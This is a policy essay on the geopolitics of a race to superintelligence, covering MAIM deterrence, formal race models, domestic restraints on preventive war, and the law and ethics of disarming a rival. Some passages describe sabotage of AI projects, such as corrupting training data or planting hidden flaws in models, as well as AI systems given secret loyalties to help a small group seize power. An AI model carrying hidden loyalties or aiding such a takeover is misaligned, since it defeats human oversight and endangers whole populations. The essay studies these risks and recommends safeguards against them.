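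B's ignorance may have been dismissed too quickly, since B could simply be slow to understand. According to IAPS, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A might also want superintelligence for the wealth it would bring, even if B showed no interest.

Their argument also implies that A can get a decisive lead only through a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves gradually, B can see where A is heading and interfere long before A is dangerous. But a sudden jump would give A's researchers the least time to learn to control the system.

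A desperate B might race harder and skip safety tests. If B then lost control of its AI, A would be in danger too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. This seems most plausible if both sides soon learn from the race that AGI doesn't bring a decisive advantage. If they learn that it does, B will become more desperate.

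B could also look for allies. Other countries that expect A to disarm them have the same interest in stopping A, and some may have less to lose. IAPS suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete.

Finally, B could try to negotiate a deal. Its threat to damage A's project gives it leverage, but that leverage shrinks as A pulls ahead, so B has to negotiate early. IAPS expects that a China worried enough to attack American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI if the United States slowed down.

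There is little evidence about which of these options a government would choose. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. But players don't have to live with the results of a war, so the game probably overstates how readily governments would fight.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep any state from trying to dominate the others. Their theory, MAIM, holds that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it, because either the rival or the AI itself could come to dominate everyone else. They also think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so a state that made a bid for dominance should expect its rivals to wreck its project.

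The threatened responses begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If these fail, rivals can escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The threats can keep the peace only if states know roughly what their rivals are building, have ways to stop it, and make clear which projects would provoke an attack.

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, B has to attack before A's project has harmed anyone. B's leaders therefore have to rely on a forecast of whether the project will succeed and what A will do with it, and that forecast could be wrong.

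The theory soon drew criticism, including from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, from David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote a reply. In later work for IAPS, Delaney collected the arguments on both sides and added some of his own. He treated the United States as the leader and China as the country that might attack.

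He reduces MAIM to three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives about a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and the same chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what states will do. Six months is nearly as long as most estimates of the current American lead, so even one successful sabotage campaign could use up most of it.

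Whether states should want MAIM to work is a separate question, which Delaney says depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and whether a future shared with China would be better or worse than one dominated by the United States. He thinks reasonable people can disagree greatly about these things.

### Objections and replies

B may find it hard to decide when to attack, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a definite event. A could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. IAPS replies that vague threats can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew its jets would never be shot down. B could also start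 with minor sabotage to show A where B's limits are. This might work in a slow race, but during an intelligence explosion A might cross B's limits before the two governments had finished testing each other.

B also has to notice the danger in time. IAPS expects American security to be too weak to stop China from tracking technical progress, and thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give China time to respond. An unexpected breakthrough could still take China by surprise. Even good spies can report only what A has built, and predicting what A will be able to do with it is much harder.

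MAIM's supporters have a reason to oppose the strictest security at AI companies. According to IAPS, somewhat weaker security would let rivals see each other's projects and stop them with cyberattacks, so they would be less likely to use missiles. But it would also let rivals steal the models. Theft might reassure a laggard, since it could catch up without fighting, but more actors would then have dangerous AI.

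Even successful sabotage may not set A back for long, since A can replace its chips, move underground or spread its training over many sites. IAPS answers that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that moving or hardening it would take time that B could use to catch up. B could also plant hidden flaws in A's models, or merely claim that it had, which might make A afraid to trust its own AI with military tasks. A false claim would take B little effort, although A would probably stop believing such claims if it never found a flaw.

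The most destructive option on IAPS's list is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would damage electronics and the power grid across much of the country and could set AI back by years. But A might see little difference between this and a nuclear attack on its cities, so B's leaders would have to be willing to risk nuclear retaliation.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM's basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. He may underrate smuggled weapons, since Ukraine got drones close enough to Russian bomber bases to attack them. But parked aircraft are easier to destroy than dozens of large buildings, and Ukraine was already at war, whereas China would be starting a war if it attacked in peacetime.

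A might also think B was bluffing. IAPS notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. If the United States ignored a threat that China meant to carry out, MAIM could cause the war it was supposed to prevent. Starting with small attacks would make the threat more believable, but an American president might find it humiliating to back down after one. Delaney suggests that the president could present the retreat as a response to America's own worries about safety.

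MAIM still has some value as a warning to a frontrunner. Its critics mostly doubt that sabotage would reliably stop an AI project or keep the peace, but even sabotage that did neither could end A's lead.

### Making AI able to survive an attack

Frelinger and Mueller want to remove much of the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its rivals. Rideout is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, however the race goes, and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible. It isn't meant to win the race or slow it.

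MAIM and Rideout give opposite advice about how well to protect data centres. Under MAIM, a data centre that no rival can destroy is a problem because its owner can safely bid for dominance. Rideout considers vulnerability the problem because it invites rivals to attack.

The Cold War comparison supports Rideout only in part. Missiles that could survive an attack made a first strike pointless, and both sides could have them at once without either being able to disarm the other. But a data centre that survives an attack can keep building the system B fears. B might also attack before A has finished protecting its sites. So resilience would calm B only if B thought it could survive whatever A eventually built. B would also need defences against A's AI-enabled forces, and A would have to let B develop them.

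### Formal models of the race

Several researchers have modelled the race as a game between two states. They reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the prize and what each state can do.

In the game from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, each of two states either cooperates or races. If both cooperate, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching the other's choice. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

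With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses the same numbers for a stag hunt, except that mutual cooperation is worth only 3, which raises the threshold to one in two. Katzke and Futerman's argument that inspections needn't be perfect therefore depends on their belief that mutual restraint is much better than racing.

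They give winning alone such a low value because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or hand a few people at home enough power to end its democracy. A government that thought it could avoid all three might value winning alone at more than 10. It would then race even if it was sure its rival would hold back. If both governments thought this way, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

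*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them gets AGI first, and the model does not fix the value of doing so. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

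Suppose the winner gets 10 and the loser 2. Each country has an even chance if both choose the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone wins 75% of the time. Accelerating alone then raises its expected payoff by 2, before subtracting the shared harm. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x) × (winner's payoff − loser's payoff), where x is the slower country's chance of winning. If the shared harm is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, mutual caution becomes stable, but a mutual race remains stable too.

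In this model the loser always gets something because AGI spreads, but a frontrunner that disarmed its rivals would change that. If the loser's payoff fell from 2 to −10, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 2 to 5. With a shared cost of 3, two countries that could have trusted each other would both race. The threat of disarmament could therefore cause a reckless race even if nobody had attacked.

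Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn ordinary returns from AI until one of them gets AGI. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any given round, because the ordinary returns then matter more. Suppose a country would still gain from accelerating after subtracting the shared cost. If the chance of AGI is 5% a round, caution needs to raise ordinary returns by only one-nineteenth of that net gain. At 50% a round, it needs to raise them by the full net gain. This suggests that trust will be hardest to maintain when a decisive lead is close.

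*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can choose to sabotage each other. They would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

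Repetition makes things worse even though fear of later punishment can keep rivals honest, as it does in one version of Abraham and colleagues' model. This fear matters less if one round might produce a decisive weapon, because a disarmed country can't punish anyone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both countries equally. Pausing is safer but slower.

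Suppose the winner takes everything, A would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. According to the paper's formulas, A pauses even if B races, as long as the harm from losing control is at least about equal to the value of a safe win. B joins the pause only if the harm is at least about 3.7 times that value. Between those thresholds, A pauses because it is in the stronger position, while B races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". If the two countries were evenly matched, there would be no such range. Both would race if the harm were below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and a mutual pause would be stable above that.

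B is easier to persuade to pause if it has less to fear from losing the race. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a win, B would join the pause once losing control of AI was about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win was good. A believable promise not to disarm B might therefore help stop the race.

But a country that pauses in this model can still win. When both countries pause, one of them wins safely, and even when A pauses and B races, A wins about 67% of the time. A real moratorium, under which nobody built superintelligence, would require A to give up a victory it expected, so the model probably makes restraint look easier for a frontrunner than it would be.

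| Model | Choices for each of the two states | Payoffs | Result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Cooperate or race | 10 each for restraint, 1 each for a race | Both outcomes are stable | Winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint |
| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated pace | A prize for coming first, minus a shared cost if anyone accelerates | Prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost | One country always gets AGI |
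| Root | Cooperate or sabotage | Economic growth, with other risks added later | Both sabotage in a single round | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | A safe win is worth 1, and losing control harms both | A strong frontrunner may pause while the laggard races | A country that pauses can still win |

In three of these models, no player can choose to attack. War, if included at all, is a risk of racing, so the models can't show whether B would strike first or A would disarm B.

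Adding such an option would matter a lot in the Subversion case. If losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, A's expected payoff from pausing is 0.57 when B races and 0.90 when B pauses too. A could therefore gain a third of the value of a safe win by forcing B to stop, if this did A no other harm. Even a frontrunner cautious enough to pause its own project would be tempted to disarm a reckless rival, and it could claim to be protecting everyone. A's pause would do little to reassure B if B expected to be disarmed.

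## Domestic politics, type of government and preventive war

The two-country model treats A as a single player that attacks whenever it expects to gain. In a real country, a leader has to order the attack, others have to carry it out, and voters or party rivals may punish the leader afterwards. Political scientists have long argued that this makes democracies less likely than autocracies to start preventive wars. Their argument matters here because most writers imagine a democratic frontrunner and AI could do the work of many of the people who might object.

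### Schweller's claim

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller asked what a dominant power does when a challenger is overtaking it. He found that declining authoritarian powers had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Democracies had made concessions, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on the challenger's type of government.

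*Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) describes two reasons why democracies might be unlikely to start preventive wars. Wars take voters' money and lives, and voters are especially reluctant to accept this when nobody has attacked them. Voters also find it immoral to kill large numbers of people because of a danger that may never arise. A leader can't prove that a preventive war avoided a worse one, so even a successful war may win few votes. George Kennan also saw a constitutional obstacle. He thought a preventive war would require secrecy and quick decisions, and that too many people in Washington shared the power to decide.

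Elected leaders may also have shorter time horizons. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), points out that a leader answers for a war fought now but can leave the results of waiting to a successor. Suppose a president in the two-country model cares only about the three years left in office. If B won't catch up until after that, the president never gains from war. If B will catch up next year, the president gains from any war that costs less than about 0.7. A dictator who expects to rule for another 20 years would accept a cost of up to about 3.5. Short terms still make elected leaders more cautious, but a president with a brief lead can't leave the problem to a successor.

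One of Schweller's cases is France in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarized. France and Britain didn't respond with force. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, later wrote that "nobody was prepared to do it". But historians disagree about how much democracy explains their inaction. Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was already far stronger than France and Britain combined. If so, they had no lead left to use. Levy thinks Britain held back mainly because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary.

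Schweller also limited his claim in two ways that matter for AI. He argued that democratic opinion and institutions discourage preventive war against strong opponents but not against weak ones. He counted only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a bloodless disarmament wouldn't appear in his data as a war.

### Israel in 1956 and the United States in 2003

Israel is a difficult case for Schweller's claim. After Egypt bought a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955, Israeli leaders expected to lose their military advantage. They thought another war was inevitable, and at first they couldn't get comparable weapons from France or the United States. Israel invaded the Sinai in October 1956. In *Democracy and Preventive War* (2001), Levy and Joseph Gochal conclude that the preventive motive may have been necessary for the war but wasn't enough to cause it. They call Schweller's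 claim too strong, though they find it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight preventive wars.

*The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai Campaign* (2015) describes a "war coalition" of Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army. They had different interests, but each thought a war would serve their own, so domestic politics helped to cause the war. Israel also planned it in secret with Britain and France, both democracies. Eden, by then prime minister, hid the plan from Parliament and from his American allies, so the British government was evidently capable of the secrecy that Kennan thought impossible in Washington.

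The Iraq war was a more open test. In October 2002, 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House of Representatives voted to let President Bush use force. Silverstone, who presented his paper three weeks before the invasion, found that many opponents in Congress rejected preventive war on principle, but that almost all of them were liberals and many other liberals voted for the war. Most supporters accepted that the threat was hard to prove and not immediate, but after September 2001, the fear that Iraq might one day help terrorists attack with weapons of mass destruction was enough to persuade them. Surveys showed that most Americans disliked the idea of preventive war in the abstract, but a majority supported this one.

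Silverstone later developed the argument in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007). He argues that American politicians and citizens shared a norm against preventive war for several decades after 1945, but that it had lost its force by 2003. He gives an example in *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"* (2009). In early 1955, President Eisenhower's military advisers and his Secretary of State wanted to attack military facilities in southern China. Eisenhower refused, saying that America sometimes had to accept heavy military disadvantages to avoid being the aggressor. He showed this restraint even against a much weaker opponent without nuclear weapons, though China was allied with the Soviet Union.

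Marc Trachtenberg's *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007) disputes the idea that Bush broke with a settled tradition, since preventive thinking had influenced several earlier presidents. Melvyn Leffler's *Think Again* cites Franklin Roosevelt, who misrepresented a German submarine's attack on the destroyer Greer in September 1941 and declared, "This is the time for prevention of attack." The two views can be reconciled, because presidents often considered preventive force but for a long time seem to have thought they couldn't openly start a war on those grounds. Roosevelt's speech also shows that a president can present a preventive act as a response to an attack.

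The norm against preventive war now seems to offer little restraint when the target is weak. Military Strategy Magazine describes how Hillary Clinton promised to use force if Iran tried to get a nuclear weapon, and how almost nobody in American politics debated the idea. The American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern.

None of these cases shows a democracy starting a preventive war against another great power, so they don't contradict the narrow version of Schweller's claim. But this restraint may not protect the rivals of a democratic frontrunner with superintelligence. If A could disarm B at little risk, B would no longer be a strong opponent in the sense that matters to A's voters. Those voters would be in much the same position as Americans considering Iraq in 2002, except that they would have more reason to fear what B might become.

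### What people say about striking first

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) surveyed 1,273 Americans and 762 Britons about a country that would soon have its first nuclear weapon. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked everyone whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites. About 53% of Americans supported the strike if the country was an autocracy and 42% if it was a democracy, compared with about 34% and 21% of Britons. Respondents tended to find a democracy less threatening and an attack on it less moral. They didn't expect the attack to do more harm to their own country or to be more likely to fail.

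This suggests that American voters would restrain their government less if the rival were China than if it were France. Some researchers argue that racism explains the effect, because respondents may imagine a democracy as a white country. If they are right, becoming a democracy might give China no extra protection. A related experiment in Brazil and China found that United Nations approval affected support for using force more than the target's type of government did. Once the researchers accounted for that approval, Chinese respondents didn't seem to distinguish between democracies and other states. China and the United States can each veto Security Council approval of an attack on themselves, so either government would probably have to disarm the other without UN approval.

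Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship. The United States could either continue a ground invasion and lose 20,000 soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. In either case, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president had already chosen the bomb. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* warned that these results should not reassure anyone who expects the public to restrain President Trump.

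But in this scenario Iran had struck first and had no nuclear weapons, so the experiment is better evidence of how Americans would fight a war than of whether they would start one. It does suggest that voters would accept a great deal once their leaders had taken them to war, which is a problem if the public would learn of a disarming attack only after it had begun.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on attacking a rival's AI project. The results could go either way. A data centre looks less frightening than a bomb, which should reduce support for an attack, but the attack might kill hardly anyone, which should increase it.

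### Who could stop an attack

A government that wanted to disarm a rival during a brief lead would probably act secretly and quickly, and would use AI for much of the work. Secrecy, speed and the use of AI would each weaken some restraints more than others.

| Restraint | If the plan is secret | If the attack takes days | If AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Learn about it afterwards | Can punish only at the next election | Have fewer relatives at risk |
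| Legislature | A few leaders may know | Votes too late | Can still limit money and AI use in advance |
| Courts | Nobody knows to sue | Rule too late | Can still enforce existing limits on AI use |
| Military officers | Those involved know | Can refuse at once | Lose most of their power |
| AI company staff | Some may know | Can refuse or warn others at once | Lose power as AI takes over their jobs |
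| Allies | Know only if A needs their help | Can punish only afterwards | May have fewer bases to withhold |

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. A disarming attack might be over before that deadline, and Congress couldn't reverse it.

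The government may also deny that the law applies. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya didn't amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. In late 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes, many of them by drone, on suspected drug boats. By this reasoning, the less an attack endangers Americans, the less power Congress has over it. An AI-run cyberattack on B's missiles might then need no congressional approval, even though it could lead to nuclear war.

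Secrecy is a common reason for not consulting Congress before an attack. When American forces raided Venezuela in January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, the administration didn't tell Congress beforehand because, it said, it feared leaks. Congress can still act earlier, for instance by forbidding certain uses of AI or refusing to fund them, but it would have to recognize the danger before anyone had proposed an attack.

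Courts have mostly stayed out of such disputes. On 13 March 2003, a week before the invasion of Iraq began, a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit that sought to stop the invasion, ruling that it was too early to decide the case.

Allies can impose heavy penalties, but usually only after an attack has begun. In 1956 the United States used Britain's need for financial help to force it out of Egypt. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the United States invaded from the south instead. A frontrunner with a decisive advantage would have less to fear from either kind of pressure, though it might still depend on allies for chips.

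Officers and company staff are best placed to stop a secret, quick attack because they would know about it in time, but AI would replace them. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. If 1,000 people know, the chance that nobody leaks is about 1 in 23,000. If 100 know, it is 37%, and if 10 know, it is 90%. One per cent is probably too high for a trained military, since the raid on Venezuela involved more than 150 aircraft and still surprised its target. A single refusal matters less than a single leak, because a leader can replace one officer who refuses. The leader would struggle to replace half of them, but with AI might not need them at all.

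AI could also be a restraint if its developers trained it to refuse unlawful orders. It would be harder to bribe or frighten than a person, and every copy might refuse at once. But whoever controlled its training could also remove that refusal from every copy.

Companies can refuse as well. In early 2026 Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for classified work. If several companies have similar models, one company's refusal may cause only a short delay. Refusal would matter much more if a single company had superintelligence, but then the government would also have much more reason to take control of it.

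Voters would not necessarily punish a president who promised to leave B alone and then attacked. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

### If AI concentrates power at home

The table assumes that A's institutions still work when its leader decides whether to attack. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could help a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and if enough of them refused, a coup could fail. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

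They describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy military AI that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties, which might persist when other institutions adopted those systems. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. They recommend that developers train AI to obey the law, check it for hidden loyalties and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

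A leader who had escaped control at home would face fewer obstacles to attacking B. Fear of losing the lead to B could also make a coup in A easier, because it is a convenient reason for giving the president emergency powers, putting AI projects under one command and keeping them secret. B's leaders might conclude that promises from A's current government were worthless, because a different group could soon control A's AI.

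Even a partial loss of democracy might make war more likely. In *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström model leaders who want to stay in office. Leaders of both full and limited democracies risk losing power if they don't stand up to foreign threats. In full democracies, leaders also lose the average voter's support if they attack a country that isn't hostile. Leaders of limited democracies face pressure to look strong without this penalty for aggression. Consistent with the model, limited democracies were more aggressive than either full democracies or dictatorships in data from 1816 to 2000. These countries had weak institutions for many reasons, so the pattern may not hold for a rich democracy whose institutions AI had weakened.

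A brief lead might not leave time for both a coup and a war. Taking over a large country could divide its armed forces and disrupt its AI projects while B was catching up. Several companies might have capable AI systems, and opponents of the coup could use them too. A leader might also attack B first and deal with domestic opponents afterwards. The institutions that could restrain the leader would then still exist, but they would have to act in time to stop the attack.

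### China, and a company acting alone

In China, the order to attack would come from Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The legislature has the formal power to declare war but doesn't restrain the party, and Xi has no election to lose. Senior generals could object, but he has removed most of them. By late January 2026, investigations and expulsions had left only one commission member besides Xi, down from six, which makes open disagreement less likely. But a leader who distrusts his generals may also distrust their assurances that an attack would work. Reliable military AI would be especially valuable to such a leader because it could replace officers he is afraid to depend on.

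But autocracies don't always attack when they could. Schweller notes that France, then ruled by an emperor, stayed out of the 1866 war between Austria and Prussia, although the winner was likely to unite Germany against France. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 but decided not to.

Chinese attitudes are also less favourable to preventive war than a theory based only on type of government would predict. In November 2008 Silverstone interviewed 120 graduate students and 18 academics at a university in Changsha, along with a general and several teachers at a military university there. They overwhelmingly rejected the Bush administration's case for striking first, which they saw as aggression and a threat to national sovereignty. Silverstone quotes an account of Mao Zedong's reasons for not striking first, chiefly that a first strike would give the enemy the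 world's sympathy.

Silverstone acknowledges that the sample was small and unrepresentative. China was also much weaker than the United States in 2008, and weak countries benefit most from a rule against preventive war. China's leaders might find the rule less attractive if they had superintelligence and expected to lose their lead. They could also break the rule while still endorsing it in public. China called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a counterattack in self-defence.

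A company that sabotaged a foreign laboratory without its government's involvement would need only its chief executive and a few engineers, not votes, generals or allies. Criminal law could deter them more than it would deter a president, because hacking is a crime and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity for official acts. But executives who expected to become more powerful than the state might not fear prosecution.

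Staff currently have more influence in AI companies than in most organizations. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within five days. Staff could also use this power to restrain a chief executive, but only while the company needs them. Once AI did most of the research, a threat to resign would have little effect, and the only remaining restraint would be a few people willing to warn the government before an attack on rivals.

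## Whether preventive disarmament can be lawful or just

International law doesn't let A attack B just because B is about to catch up. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The exceptions are force the target state consents to, force the Security Council authorizes, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

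Because the ban covers threats, an ultimatum like the one Russell proposed would break it even if the other side gave in. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by unlawfully threatening another with force. So if A used such a threat to make B sign a treaty giving up its AI programme, B could later lawfully disregard the treaty.

### Acting before the first blow

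Many lawyers think a state may defend itself shortly before an attack begins. They usually cite the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces crossed the border and set it on fire in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to the law firm ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, states have come to accept preemptive self-defence against an imminent threat, but preventive war has no valid basis under the UN Charter.

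B's AI programme would fall far short of Webster's test. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. Training a model doesn't harm anyone abroad, and B's leaders may not have decided how to use it.

A's best legal argument is that imminence should depend on how much time the defender has left to act. ARROWS describes the core of the modern standard as whether the defender is about to lose its chance to defend itself. If B's next system could disarm A within minutes, A's last chance might come months before any attack.

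But a closing window only affects when A may act against an attack it has good reason to expect. A would still need evidence that B meant to attack, not just a forecast that B will soon be able to. The closing-window argument also fits B, the laggard, better than it fits A. While A is building a decisive lead, B is about to lose the ability to defend itself, whereas if A waits, it may end up level with B and able to deter it. A reading of the law loose enough to let A attack B this year would probably have let B attack A last year.

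The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2003 the Bush administration's formal legal case for invading Iraq rested mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, although its speeches were about future dangers. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the 2026 American attack on Iran met neither of the Charter's main exceptions, since the United States never asked the Council for authorization and Iran wasn't attacking anyone at the time. Senaratne and Mahingoda think such cases have stretched a narrow exception into a broad doctrine of preventive force. The law could change if enough states accepted that doctrine, but for now the cases mostly show that powerful countries can break the law without much punishment.

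### How the law treats sabotage

Covert sabotage is easier to defend legally than a missile strike. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting the data a rival uses to train its models would probably not be a use of force, so the saboteur wouldn't need to claim self-defence. The sabotage might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. They think this depends on the saboteur's aim. Corrupting data to dictate China's policy might be coercion, while carefully limited interference with its research might not be.

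The legal boundaries for cyber operations are unclear because states have said little about them. Many lawyers call Stuxnet a use of force, but as of early 2024 no state had done so. States also disagree about whether violating another country's sovereignty in cyberspace is unlawful in itself. Lawfare reports that Britain doesn't accept that it is, and relies on the rule against intervention instead.

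A might therefore be able to spoil a training run lawfully, but it could hardly disarm B lawfully. Permanently removing B's choice to build advanced AI would clearly be coercion. Disabling B's nuclear missiles would very probably be a use of force even if nobody died, and B might then have a right to fight back.

### A treaty that would permit attacks

States could try to make some attacks lawful by agreeing to them in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Any site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to accept monitoring.

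*Article XII*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, would let members sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware to stop someone from developing superintelligence. Unless time was short, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions. They would also have to publish their reasons and the conditions under which they would stop. They couldn't use an attack to annex territory or change a government. A council would review each attack, and other members would promise not to retaliate against one that followed the rules.

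Members would arguably have consented to such attacks, but the draft also covers countries that never joined. For those it relies on Article 51, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the threat may require preemptive action, which raises the same difficulty with imminence. The draft also would not help a frontrunner that wants to keep its own superintelligence, because it forbids superintelligence everywhere. A would be the first country the others could attack.

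### Three moral reasons to attack

An illegal attack might still be morally right. The main arguments are that A could prevent a worse war, keep superintelligence from a tyrant, or stop an AI that nobody controls.

Suppose an attack would kill a million people, while waiting carries a 5% chance of a war that kills 100 million. Attacking then means one million expected deaths instead of five million. But if the attack itself has more than about a 4% chance of starting the larger war, waiting is better. Silverstone, interviewed in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, says that in the vast majority of cases he examined, going back to Athens and Sparta, the attack failed to neutralize the future threat. A superintelligence might do better than those armies, but A would have to be very sure of this before killing a million people.

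The argument about tyranny is strongest if AI could keep a government in power forever, since permanent tyranny could do more harm than a war. But attacking would also give A's leader unrivalled power, and nobody could later remove a leader who abused it. Chinese leaders could make the same argument about an American president they considered dangerous.

The argument about uncontrolled AI applies whatever B's character or intentions. Even a friendly democracy could lose control of a system, and its own citizens would be among the victims. This argument seems to merit the most weight of the three, but it supports only stopping the dangerous project, not destroying B's missiles, except to protect A from retaliation. It also applies to A's own AI. Rendall and colleagues see loss of control as a danger of the race itself, so a frontrunner that got ahead by neglecting safety would have helped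 create the emergency it cited as justification.

### Walzer, Luban, and Buchanan and Keohane

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer rejects the Caroline standard as too strict. He would let a state strike first if its enemy has shown that it intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly magnify the risk. He thinks Israel met these conditions in June 1967, when Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. He doesn't think a rival's growing power is enough to justify a first strike.

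A could probably meet the condition about waiting, since its lead is about to end, but it would struggle to meet the others. An AI programme has so many peaceful uses that it is poor evidence of preparation for war, and wanting to catch up isn't an intent to injure. A would need stronger evidence, such as a rival's orders to use its new system against A as soon as it was ready.

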